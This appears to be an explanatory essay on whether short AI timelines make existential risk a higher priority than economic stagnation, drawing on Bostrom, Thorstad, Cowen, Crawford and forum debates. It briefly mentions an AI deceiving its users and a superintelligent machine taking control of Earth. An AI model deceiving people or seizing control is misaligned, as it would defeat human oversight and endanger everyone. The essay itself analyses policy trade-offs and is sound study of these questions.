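# How short AI timelines affect the priority of existential risk against concerns about slowing progress

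## Short timelines, existential risk and two meanings of slowing progress

Some people who care about humanity's long-run prospects work mainly on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Others worry more about stagnation, a lasting fall in the rate of scientific, technological or economic progress. The choice between these priorities changes if AI able to transform the world may arrive within about ten years. Ten years is little time for a reform of science funding to improve living standards. It may also be little time to learn how to make such AI safe, which is why some people now propose to slow its development.

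### The basic terms

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. In the first, humanity dies out early. In the second, which he calls permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form that is irreparably bad. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

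The two worries overlap if progress stops for good, which counts as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's scheme, unlike a century of slow growth followed by a recovery. Bostrom thought that the rapid change of modern times made a permanent plateau look less imminent, though he could imagine a stable global regime that blocked further technology. The word "early" in the first class also matters, because the catastrophe is going extinct too soon. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe.

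Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky (2016) set out the term for a grantmaking organisation in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and added more concrete tests. AI would probably qualify if it could, unaided, do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drove a change on that scale. It would probably also qualify if it could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons could count too, if they became the main driver of such a change. The term is broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, because AI could be transformative without matching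 people at everything.

Open Philanthropy, the organisation Karnofsky wrote for, later reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Some economists use a stricter definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), for example, reserves "transformative AI" for AI that would let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Two forecasters who seem to disagree by a decade may therefore be predicting different events.

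AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, and "short" timelines put it within about ten years. In 2016 Karnofsky said only that the chance of it arriving within twenty years was at least 10%. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek wrote after a conference in September 2025, reports that the leaders of frontier AI companies spoke of years rather than decades.

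Safety research is work on making advanced AI do what its developers and users intend without causing catastrophe. In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Max Daniel (2021) gives the example of making AI systems transparent enough for people to tell whether a system is trying to deceive its users.

### Two meanings, and two kinds of progress

People use "slowing progress" for both a diagnosis and a proposal, which causes confusion. The diagnosis is that innovation has already been slowing down, although hardly anyone wanted it to. The proposal is that governments or companies should deliberately hold back some technology, above all AI, so that safety work can keep up. Someone can accept both, believing that ordinary science has become sluggish and needs reviving but that AI companies should go more slowly.

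"Progress" can mean how fast the whole economy grows or how fast AI advances, and an argument about one often fails for the other. In a comment under Daniel's post, the pseudonymous blogger Applied Divinity Studies wrote that it is hard to argue that progress on a cheap malaria vaccine will bring about superintelligence in the next couple of decades. Someone who fears advanced AI therefore has no obvious reason to oppose the vaccine. The blogger added that this depends on the time scale. If AI is a hundred years off, general growth has a century to contribute to it, and someone worried about AI might have more reason to worry about growth.

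A slow economy also does not imply slow progress in AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes rapid growth in what AI systems can do alongside disappointing economic effects outside narrow applications such as coding. One reason for such a gap is that innovation needs more than intelligence. In a paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the economist Ben Jones shows that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI supplied unlimited intelligence.

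Productivity figures may also lag behind AI because of how they account for know-how. Chad Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, describes a "productivity J-curve" that tends to follow a new technology with many uses. A firm that adopts AI has to train its workers and redesign the way it operates. It records the cost as an expense, but the resulting know-how does not count as output, so productivity at first looks worse than it is. Later the know-how helps to produce goods but is not counted as an input, so productivity looks better than it is. In work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, Syverson found that for earlier technologies the first phase could last well beyond a decade. That is longer than a short AI timeline, so AI able to transform the economy could exist before its effects were clear in the productivity figures.

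### Why people think progress has been slowing

The worry about stagnation rests on two bodies of evidence, and they have aged differently.

The more familiar meaning is a slowdown in productivity growth. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and its growth limits how fast incomes can rise over the long run. In the United States, by Syverson's figures, it grew at nearly 3.0% a year in 1995–2004 and at about 1.5% a year through the 2010s. Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3.0% growth and in about 47 years at 1.5%. Productivity growth also slowed in most other economies from the middle or late 2000s.

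American productivity has grown faster recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts productivity growth in nonfarm business at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% over the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is also 2.1%, so the United States has returned to its normal pace rather than entered a boom. Syverson, who counts from mid-2022 to exclude the distortions of the pandemic, gets about 2.2%. If growth stayed at 2.2% for a decade, income per person would end up 7% higher than if it had grown at 1.5%.

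Nobody yet knows how much AI has contributed to the acceleration in productivity growth. Syverson doubts that AI alone set it off, because it began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy and coincided with a rise in business formation and job changes. When he compared industries, those that had adopted AI more widely by 2025 tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the relationship was weak enough that chance could explain it. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity growth rose a lot with little AI use. The correlation more than doubles without retail, though Syverson warns that excluding a data point because it doesn't fit is statistically questionable.

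The other body of evidence concerns how much research it takes to produce new ideas. Research productivity is roughly the amount of progress a given research effort yields. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that this productivity may be halving about every 13 years across the economy, with sharp declines in agriculture, cancer research and computer chips. If that is right, keeping progress steady requires research effort to double every 13 years, so the number of researchers or their equipment must grow by about 5.5% a year. Over half a century, the effort would have to grow about fourteenfold. A country can manage this for a while by sending more people into science, but the size of its population limits how long it can continue.

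The American recovery weakens the claim that growth is stuck at the pace of the 2010s. It does much less to weaken the claim that each new discovery is getting more expensive, because productivity can pick up for some years when firms spread existing technology faster or reorganise. The second claim is the better reason to worry about the long run. It is also the one that AI systems able to do the work of human researchers would most directly undermine.

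### How the two concerns met

Much of the present debate took shape in an exchange between effective altruists and the progress movement on the Effective Altruism Forum in the early summer of 2021. Effective altruism tries to work out, often with explicit numbers, how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now. The progress movement, often called "progress studies", is made up of writers and organisations who want to understand progress and speed it up. It has always been a loose coalition. Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), count among its members libertarian advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", campaigners for more housing and reformers of research institutions.

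Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted his comparison on 31 May and called it "somewhat cartoonish". He wrote that longtermists and the progress movement mostly agreed about the past, including that the Industrial Revolution did an enormous amount for human well-being. But longtermists' list of the most consequential developments in history would also include the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb, which gave humanity the means to destroy itself. The two sides disagreed more about the future. The progress movement feared that growth might soon be over. Longtermists feared that people would manage progress badly, and they expected it to accelerate anyway, mostly because of AI, so a view about AI timelines was part of the disagreement from the start.

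Jason Crawford, a leading writer of the progress movement, found the description fair. Within days he posted his own questions under the title *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* ("XR" stands for existential risk). He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides like the trip and agree that faster would be better as long as the car does not crash. The existential-risk side thinks the car is out of control and wants a better grip on the steering wheel before accelerating, and perhaps even wants to brake. The progress side thinks the car is already losing speed and wants to get it moving again, with better steering as a secondary concern. Crawford then asked how the existential-risk side weighed costs against benefits, whether it saw technology as good or bad by default, what moral and social progress would look like in practice, and what it thought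 of the passengers shouting to turn round.

Crawford had the impression that many longtermists considered work on progress harmful. Several people replied that they did not, and that if they wanted anything slowed, it was specific fields such as advanced AI. One commenter asked where the next dollar or hour would do the most good, given that the world already spends about 2% of its output on research and development and almost nobody works on existential risk. Another observed that only a small part of any general economic expansion goes to either the most dangerous activities or preventing disaster, so efforts aimed directly at the dangers have far more leverage. Crawford wondered whether most people on each side regarded the other's work as somewhere between valuable and unimportant, and so disagreed only about priorities, but he doubted that this fully explained the disagreement.

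The car image is limited because a car has only one speed, while the economy and AI can move at different speeds, and so can different technologies. Longtermists used the term "differential technological development" for exploiting this by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. When Crawford discussed the subject again in 2024 with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, he agreed that progress does not have a single speed. But slowing AI had become a political issue by then, and he complained that wanting to steer technology easily turns into generic calls to slow or pause a whole field.

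### Five positions

The exchange of 2021 had two sides. With short timelines in view it is more useful to separate five positions, some of which the same person can hold together:

- If transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, preventing an existential catastrophe matters more than raising the general rate of progress.
- Stagnation remains the larger worry, because progress is fragile and people know better how to revive it than how to prevent speculative catastrophes.
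- Slower progress, and slower AI in particular, would give safety research time that it would otherwise lack.
- Faster progress lowers the total risk, because it brings protective knowledge and wealth sooner and shortens the period in which humanity is vulnerable.
- Speed is worth some risk for the sake of people who are alive now, many of whom will die before slower progress could help them.

These positions differ mainly on how soon transformative AI will come and whether slowing AI makes it safer. The timing matters because a reform that raises growth over fifty years would have its full effect before transformative AI arrives if that is sixty years away, but only a few years of effect if it is six. Whether slowing AI makes it safer depends on what researchers, companies and governments would do with the extra time.

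## The case that near AI puts existential risk first

The argument for putting existential risk ahead of growth predates the expectation of transformative AI within ten years, and part of it holds no matter when AI arrives. Short timelines strengthen the argument because they leave growth policies less time to work and put the danger within the lifetimes of people already alive.

### An argument that needs no timeline

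*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for faster technological progress. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year that humanity takes to reach them wastes resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run simulated human minds, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second. On these numbers, an altruist could do hardly anything better than make technology advance slightly faster.

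Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. An existential catastrophe would eliminate all the years that would have followed, whereas a delay loses only the years it lasts. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years if it cuts existential risk by one percentage point. People can realistically speed up or slow technology by years or decades, which is far less.

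Compounding alone does not exempt faster growth from this comparison. If growth eventually runs into physical limits, a higher growth rate only means that humanity reaches them sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord has since worked out more fully what reaching them sooner would be worth.

The argument depends on counting future lives at close to full weight. Bostrom thought it could still hold with some discounting of the future, but a steady discount of even 1% a year would defeat it. At that rate, the whole future is worth only as much as a hundred years at full weight, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year. The argument favours whichever speed of technological progress is safer, so anyone who believes that faster progress lowers risk can accept all of it.

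A more practical argument is that existential risk is neglected. In the replies to *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out how little effort goes to existential risk compared with research and development. He mentioned Ord's suggested target of 0.1% of world output, which is about what the world spends on ice cream. Reaching it would take about a thousand times the spending of 2021. If that is right, research and development, at about 2% of world output, received about 20,000 times as much money as work to reduce existential risk.

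Todd's best guess was that speeding up technology does good on balance. He accepted that someone with an exceptional aptitude for work on progress might be 10 to 100 times more effective there, which could reverse the ranking for that person. His case for putting existential risk first was about the next unit of effort, and it weakens as spending on risk grows. Another participant, an AI alignment researcher, compared the choice to one between investments that return 200 and 50 per dollar, where the better investment should get all the money until its opportunities run out. This researcher would put all of a few million dollars into reducing existential risk, but not all of a budget of trillions.

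The ratio of 20,000 to one exaggerates the difference, because the progress movement wants to change how institutions choose and fund research, not just add to the world's research budget, and few people work on such reforms. One commenter who raised this comparison still had the impression that the reforms were less neglected than existential risk, partly because many people outside the movement work on similar things, but nobody in the thread measured the difference.

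The neglect has also become more uneven since 2021. Todd estimated in a comment under *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that AI already received more than 60% of the effective altruist resources that went to catastrophic risk, though that total was small. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post about a spending estimate by the economist Charles Jones, still put the shortfall at a factor of more than a thousand. The similarity to Todd's figure may be a coincidence, since Ord's ice-cream target and Jones's estimate are different benchmarks.

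### What short timelines add

If transformative AI is sixty years away, most of the people who will have to make it safe are still children or have not been born. They will know more about the technology than anyone does now, and they will probably be richer. Someone who cares about existential risk could reasonably invest in growth or education and leave the technical work to them. If transformative AI is ten years away, the people who will build, study and regulate it are already at work or in training, so the work can't be left to a later generation.

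Short timelines also reduce what a growth policy can achieve. Suppose a government reforms the way it funds science. New institutions take time to set up, and research takes time to turn into products, so nothing happens to growth for ten years. After that the economy grows by 0.1 percentage points a year more than it would have done. Suppose too that transformative AI, when it comes, takes over as the main source of growth, so that the reform adds nothing further. The gains then depend heavily on the date:

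| Years until transformative AI | Years in which the reform raises growth | Extra output when AI arrives | Extra output accumulated by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | none | none |
| 15 | 5 | 0.5% | about 5 days' output |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0% | under 3 weeks' output |
| 40 | 30 | 3.0% | about 5½ months' output |
| 60 | 50 | 5.1% | about 15 months' output |

The accumulated gains in the last column exclude other growth and are not discounted. They rise much faster than the number of effective years because the extra output starts small and builds up. Going from ten effective years to thirty triples the gain in annual output but multiplies the accumulated gain by about nine.

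This result depends heavily on the lag. A reform that raised growth immediately would still add 0.5% to output by the fifth year, and some measures that the progress movement supports, such as letting in more skilled immigrants, could work that fast. Uncertainty about when AI will arrive also weakens the result. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or forty should expect the slow reform to add about 1.5% to output, half of what it would add if AI were certainly forty years away. A very good policy may still be good at half its value, so a moderate chance of early AI isn't enough to dismiss growth reforms, and the argument has to rest mostly on the size of the AI risk.

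AI may also end stagnation by itself, which is a further reason to expect less from growth policy. In *Most Important Century*, Karnofsky argues that an ability to copy human minds could lead to an explosion in productivity. A country's population would then no longer limit its research effort, because computers could do researchers' work, and a country can build computers much faster than it can raise and educate children.

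A successful reform would then matter less even if it had decades to work. If the reform made the economy 3% larger after forty years, its whole gain would equal about a year and a half of growth at 2% a year. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the same gain would take about six weeks, so the reform would put the economy only about six weeks ahead.

AI could thus end stagnation even if no one had worked on that problem, but a richer economy with better science funding may still build AI that it cannot control. This asymmetry is most of what short timelines add to the case, and it depends on AI raising growth as much as Karnofsky expects. If physical experiments and regulators keep innovation slow, a reform that removes those obstacles could become more valuable once AI arrives, because there would be more ideas for them to hold back.

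### Why the conclusion need not rest on longtermism

On a person-affecting view, here meaning that only effects on people who already exist matter, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. In 2003 Bostrom put this loss at an average of 40 years for each of about six billion people. By his reckoning, extinction was then a disaster of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, and reducing existential risk was "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Where someone should direct their effort would depend on what they were best placed to do.

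This calculation depends heavily on when the danger arrives. Suppose the people now alive are spread evenly in age from 0 to 80 and each would otherwise die at 80. They have 40 years left on average, as in Bostrom's estimate. If AI kills everyone in five years, each person loses about 35 years on average, so cutting the probability by one percentage point is worth about four months of life per person. If AI kills everyone in forty years, half of them will already have died of other causes and the rest will lose an average of 20 years, so the same cut is worth only about five weeks per person.

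By contrast, the growth reform is worth nothing to these people if AI comes in five years, and about three and a half months' income each if it comes in forty. Someone who cares only about the present generation could reasonably choose the reform if AI is forty years away. If it is five years away, they would have to choose safety, unless a one-point cut in risk were far harder to achieve than a reform of science funding.

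The weak point is still how hard it is to reduce the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, writing partly with AI, objects that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times more cheaply than safety research. That implies a figure of about $10 million per life for safety research. American agencies place roughly that value on a life when they decide whether a regulation is worth its cost, so the figure looks like a limit on what one should be willing to pay and tells us little about what safety research costs for each life it saves.

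The $5,000 figure is more useful as a benchmark. At $5,000 per life, a billion dollars saves 200,000 lives. With about eight billion people alive, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would save as many in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 40,000. Whether any existing programme achieves that is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe the catastrophes it prevents. But the required reduction is small enough that the claim does not depend on counting trillions of future people.

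One participant in the 2021 thread argued that work on AI and biological risks did more for people alive today, per unit of effort, than the progress movement's programme. The commenter thought the best case for making progress the top priority would combine a strong preference for the present generation over all later ones, for citizens of rich countries over the world's poor, and for technology in the next few decades over technology in 2121. If AI timelines are short, the last preference no longer supports putting progress first, because the danger from AI falls in those same decades.

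A person-affecting view also gives a reason for haste. If very advanced technology could greatly extend life, people alive today would benefit only if it arrived before they died. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view must weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. He returned to this argument in 2026. The case for safety is therefore easier to accept without longtermism, but safety no longer always takes priority over speed.

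### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward for it. However unlikely you find the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that its size multiplied by its probability exceeds the value of your wallet. Someone who always decides by this calculation will hand over the wallet, which is clearly the wrong result.

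Crawford suspected that the case for prioritizing existential risk works in the same way. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, he asked whether there was any sacrifice its supporters would refuse to make. He thought that people who would slow progress and delay the end of poverty by a century, all for a slight reduction in existential risk, had fallen for a mugging. During the discussion he scaled down Bostrom's exchange rate, asking: if reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, is reducing it by 0.001% worth a delay of 10,000 years?

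One participant would make that trade in the abstract but distrusted it in practice, because nobody can recognise a 0.001% reduction. Anyone with a clever idea and a billion dollars could claim at least that much effect. Another participant pointed out that Bostrom did not give full weight to the view that produces such trades. In his book *Superintelligence*, he rejected a future that denied existing people even one galaxy's worth of resources out of millions, including when other beings could get more well-being from those resources.

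Most of the replies, however, denied that the probabilities were tiny. The alignment researcher guessed that the AI safety community as a whole could lower existential risk by about three percentage points. Crawford answered that the debate was about the difference a particular programme makes, which can be very small even when the total risk is large. But this is true of nearly every collective effort. One more donation to a referendum campaign for pro-innovation reforms will almost certainly not change the result, though the campaign as a whole may well change it. Another commenter pointed out that the progress movement could justify its own work with equally suspicious arithmetic. Raising the growth of the world economy by a ten-millionth of a percent would be worth billions of dollars a year if the gain compounded for centuries.

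These replies succeed against the general charge, but they don't justify every use of Bostrom's exchange rate. Crawford was right to be suspicious of a proposal that relies on a 0.001% effect.

Near AI changes the charge because a mugging needs vast stakes as well as a tiny probability. When the danger threatens people alive today, the stakes are eight billion lives, which is a very large number but far smaller than the 10¹⁵ future lives that Crawford objected to. The billion-dollar programme above would cost each living person about 12 cents and lower their chance of dying by one in 40,000. Most people would consider that a bargain if the programme really had that effect.

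A more serious problem is whether anyone can know that it has that effect. Collier and Crawford say the progress movement tends to invoke Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be expressed in probabilities, and to refuse to estimate the chance that AI leads to doom. A participant on the other side shared part of this worry, and was less troubled by multiplying probabilities by stakes than by the possibility that they had deceived themselves about the probabilities.

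Someone who refuses to give a number still has to choose, since a government that spends nothing on AI safety is also making a bet. But the lack of a number is a good reason to prefer work whose effects someone can check. Testing whether a safety technique works on today's AI systems gives more grounds for confidence than estimating that a new organisation will reduce risk by a fraction of a percent.

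### High continuing risk and the "time of perils"

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts nearly all of longtermists' assumptions, including that future lives count fully. He still argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it today is worth much less than they suppose.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

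If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. The benefit of the cut is the product of the two, which is *f* × *v* because *r* cancels. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future after this century is shorter, and the two effects balance exactly.

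If prevention is measured in percentage points instead, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable doesn't add much to the value of prevention when the risk is high. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth less than five present centuries.

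The economist Tyler Cowen has reached a similar view less formally. Eisenpress quotes him as expecting advanced civilisation to last another 600 or 700 years, which would make faster growth over that period worth a good deal and extreme caution not worth much. In Thorstad's model, an expected future of that length corresponds to a risk of about 13% per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for the present century. Ord, however, draws the opposite conclusion about what to do.

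The difference lies in what happens afterwards. Ord and many others believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, a dangerous period that will end if humanity survives it. Thorstad adds this to the model by letting the risk stay at 20% for a number of centuries and then fall to a low level for good. He then calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The results below are in centuries of human life:

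| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad illustrates how the duration of a risk matters with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

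He doubts the usual explanations of why the danger should end. Closer cooperation between countries would help only to a limited extent. If a country with 5% of the world's population joined a united world, safety would become about twenty times more important to whoever decides. For India and China, which each hold more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids but would do little against a superintelligent machine that had already taken control of Earth. For lack of space, he does not discuss the possibility that AI might end the danger itself, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks.

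That explanation matters most if AI is near. Suppose most of the danger comes from the arrival of transformative AI, and humanity either loses control at that point or gets AI that helps protect it from then on. The dangerous period then lasts decades at most. Even if it lasts a century, under the formula, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20 centuries when the later risk is 0.1%, and 200 centuries when it is 0.01%. Short timelines make the period even shorter, which meets one of the two conditions Thorstad says the argument needs.

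They do not provide the other condition, a very low risk afterwards. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about 0.01% per century, so the bottom row of the table requires human-made risk to disappear almost completely. AI that follows its users' intentions would not achieve this alone, because some users would ask it for new weapons. It would also have to make defence easier than attack, or support institutions strong enough to stop attackers. Thorstad's reply to Sagan applies here too. If powerful technology makes the present dangerous, the much more powerful technology that AI produces could make the future more dangerous.

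So a temporary danger would answer Thorstad's objection, but nobody has shown that this one is temporary, so we should assign a probability to it. Even with only a 10% chance that the risk lasts one century and then falls to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about two centuries of human life, twenty times its value in the simple model.

Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis zero probability still doesn't have to put growth first. In the simple model, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth ten years of human existence. A reform that made every later century 3% better would be worth about twelve years, because the expected future is four centuries long. The two values are close, and the second is generous to growth because it treats 3% more output as 3% more value, even though extra income matters less to people who are already rich.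 It also assumes the reform keeps its effect for centuries, which early AI makes doubtful. Thorstad grants that some ways of reducing existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and his models don't weaken that case.

### Safety work also has lags

Short timelines count against a growth reform because it takes too long to work, and the same may be true of safety research. New researchers need years of training. A promising method has to pass tests on large AI systems, and companies then have to adopt it. If all of this takes five years and AI arrives in five years, the research achieves as little as the reform. If AI is ten years away, the research has five years to make a difference, while the reform still has none. The timing advantage of safety work therefore depends on its taking effect sooner than the reform, and it is largest when AI is roughly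 five to fifteen years away.

Crawford wondered in 2021 what anyone could usefully do about AI safety at such an early stage. One reply argued that even if no real research progress were possible until AI was much closer, it would still make sense to explain the problem to future researchers before they made up their minds, help people into policy careers, improve introductory courses, and run research groups so that experienced teams would exist when the world needed them. This is a good answer if AI is fifteen years away, but if it is three years away, a scholarship for a student who wants to work in government will probably help too late.

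Very short timelines favour safety measures that people already know how to carry out, such as testing systems before release, protecting them from theft and restricting what they may do without supervision. Safety work done later has the advantage that researchers can study systems resembling the dangerous ones instead of guessing what those will look like. But some problems may take a fixed number of years to solve however many people work on them, which is one reason some people would rather slow AI down than only spend more on safety.

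The alignment researcher in the thread argued that even if the existential risk exceeds 90% and people can hardly change it, no other work is better than safety work, and work on progress does not matter because everyone dies before it has any effect. That reasoning is right about reforms that take decades but wrong about help that arrives at once, such as treating a sick child this year. For someone who believes both that AI is a few years away and that safety work can no longer make a difference, the best use of money is to relieve suffering quickly, rather than to fund safety or growth.

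## The case that stagnation remains the larger worry

Many people in the progress movement know the arguments for putting existential risk first and still think growth deserves more attention, though for different reasons. Crawford believes that progress can easily stop, and that nobody can foresee future dangers well enough to plan around them. Cowen expects civilisation to last only some centuries more, which makes the growth rate over those centuries matter a great deal. The investor Peter Thiel thinks that a stagnant society is heading for disaster anyway. A reply to one of these arguments may not answer the other two, and the prospect of AI within ten years affects each differently.

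### Why progress might stop

In his dialogue with Collier (Collier and Crawford), Crawford says that inventive periods were usually brief, and that the Industrial Revolution was the first to keep going and accelerate. If he is right, progress is the exception and people have to work to keep it up. Effective altruists, in his experience, treat technology as almost unstoppable and think their best efforts might delay it by a decade or two. In the discussion under Daniel's post, Peter Hartree reports a related claim about culture by the physicist David Deutsch, that something like the Enlightenment "tried to happen" several times.

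Crawford thinks the present threat to progress is mainly cultural. In an interview from early 2025, Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he recalls that people in the 1960s still dreamed of flying cars and moon bases. Since the 1970s, he says, fear of technology has grown and produced a "vetocracy", a society in which many groups can block a project. He wants schools to teach where modern living standards came from, because people easily take them for granted. *The Unlimited Horizon, part 2*, from his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, notes that the average American lacked today's basic comforts until the mid-twentieth century.

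Crawford expects movements like this one to take about a decade to reach the mainstream and two or three decades to change policy. The progress movement took off in 2019, when Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for "progress studies" in *The Atlantic*, so on his schedule it would change policy between about 2039 and 2049. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, most of the movement's cultural work will come too late to affect how the world receives the technology.

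Crawford's other main claim is that people predict dangers badly, and the dialogue with Collier gives an example. When Bostrom introduced the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, he thought the world might need to build general AI faster as a defence against self-replicating nanotechnology. Many people who share his concern for existential risk now want AI to develop more slowly, so acting on his earlier view would have sped up the technology they now fear most.

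Crawford therefore suspects that the best protection is a general increase in knowledge, technology, infrastructure and wealth, which would help against dangers nobody has thought of. Deutsch similarly argues that nearly all the civilisations that perished could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, such as better farming or better weapons. The blogger Applied Divinity Studies replied that this may be true of civilisations at war with one another but does not apply to global catastrophes. Better weapons can save one country from its neighbour but may endanger every country if they all have them.

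Commenting on Daniel's post, Crawford also argued that adding one or two percentage points to annual growth was much more obviously achievable than stopping an AI catastrophe. He reasoned that economists have history, data and theory to draw on, and that a failed growth policy leaves time to try another. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that neither side can experiment on what it cares about most. Nobody can test a policy on the whole world to see whether output rises, but researchers can test a safety proposal on existing AI systems within hours or weeks. Shah accepted that work on growth has better historical data. He found it plausible that safety researchers were ten times as likely as people working on growth to discover too late that they had worked on the wrong things, but he thought a factor of a thousand was indefensible.

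Shah's argument is stronger for work on today's systems, though we may learn little about a much stronger system by testing a weak one. Crawford's target was also very ambitious, because adding 1.5 percentage points to annual growth would reverse the entire fall in American productivity growth between the boom around 2000 and the 2010s. No rich country has a policy known to do that.

### What a higher growth rate is worth

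In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen argues for maximising the sustainable rate of economic growth. According to Hartree, existential risk was much more prominent in early drafts, and Cowen played it down after the judge Richard Posner and others began writing about it. Cowen agrees that the world should put more resources into reducing existential risk, but he thinks that most people should concentrate on growth and only a minority on safety. Hartree adds that many more people can contribute to growth than to safety.

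Cowen differs from Bostrom mainly on how long the future will last. In a talk at Stanford, he estimated that humanity has 600 or 700 more years, though he later described the estimate as half joking and half serious. If humanity has 700 years left, cutting the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point adds seven years to its expected future. Bostrom valued the same reduction at 10 million years. Cowen also doesn't accept the prospect of settling space as a reason to assume a longer future. He calls that argument another kind of Pascal's wager, in which nothing on Earth matters except leaving it.

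Daniel calculated how much a higher growth rate matters over 500 years. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and one that grows at 3% doubles about every 23 years. The slower economy would double about 14 times and the faster one about 21 times, leaving the faster one roughly a hundred times as large. Daniel compared the choice to the ancient Greeks deciding whether civilisation should end at the living standards of 1900 or of 2020.

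The factor of a hundred describes output, and well-being probably rises much less. Economists commonly assume that each doubling of income improves life by the same amount. On that assumption, 21 doublings improve life one and a half times as much as 14, which is still a large gain from one percentage point of growth.

If the danger comes early, a short horizon also doesn't establish that growth matters more. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of ending civilisation almost at once, and that humanity can otherwise expect another 875 years. The expected future is still 700 years, as Cowen guessed. Cutting the risk to 18% would add 17.5 years, which is worth as much as making life 2.5% better throughout the 700 years. A lasting rise in the growth rate could be worth more than that, but a reform that works for ten years before AI arrives probably could not.

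Crawford takes a longer view than Cowen and wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years. He objected that longtermists talk about progress arriving a few centuries earlier when the growth rate is what matters. Daniel replied that he expected physical limits to end growth at familiar rates within thousands of years, if not hundreds. He quotes a calculation that if demand for power keeps growing at its current rate, in 1,350 years humanity will use as much power as the sun produces, and in 2,450 years as much as all the stars in the Milky Way produce. At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶ in ten thousand years, but the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

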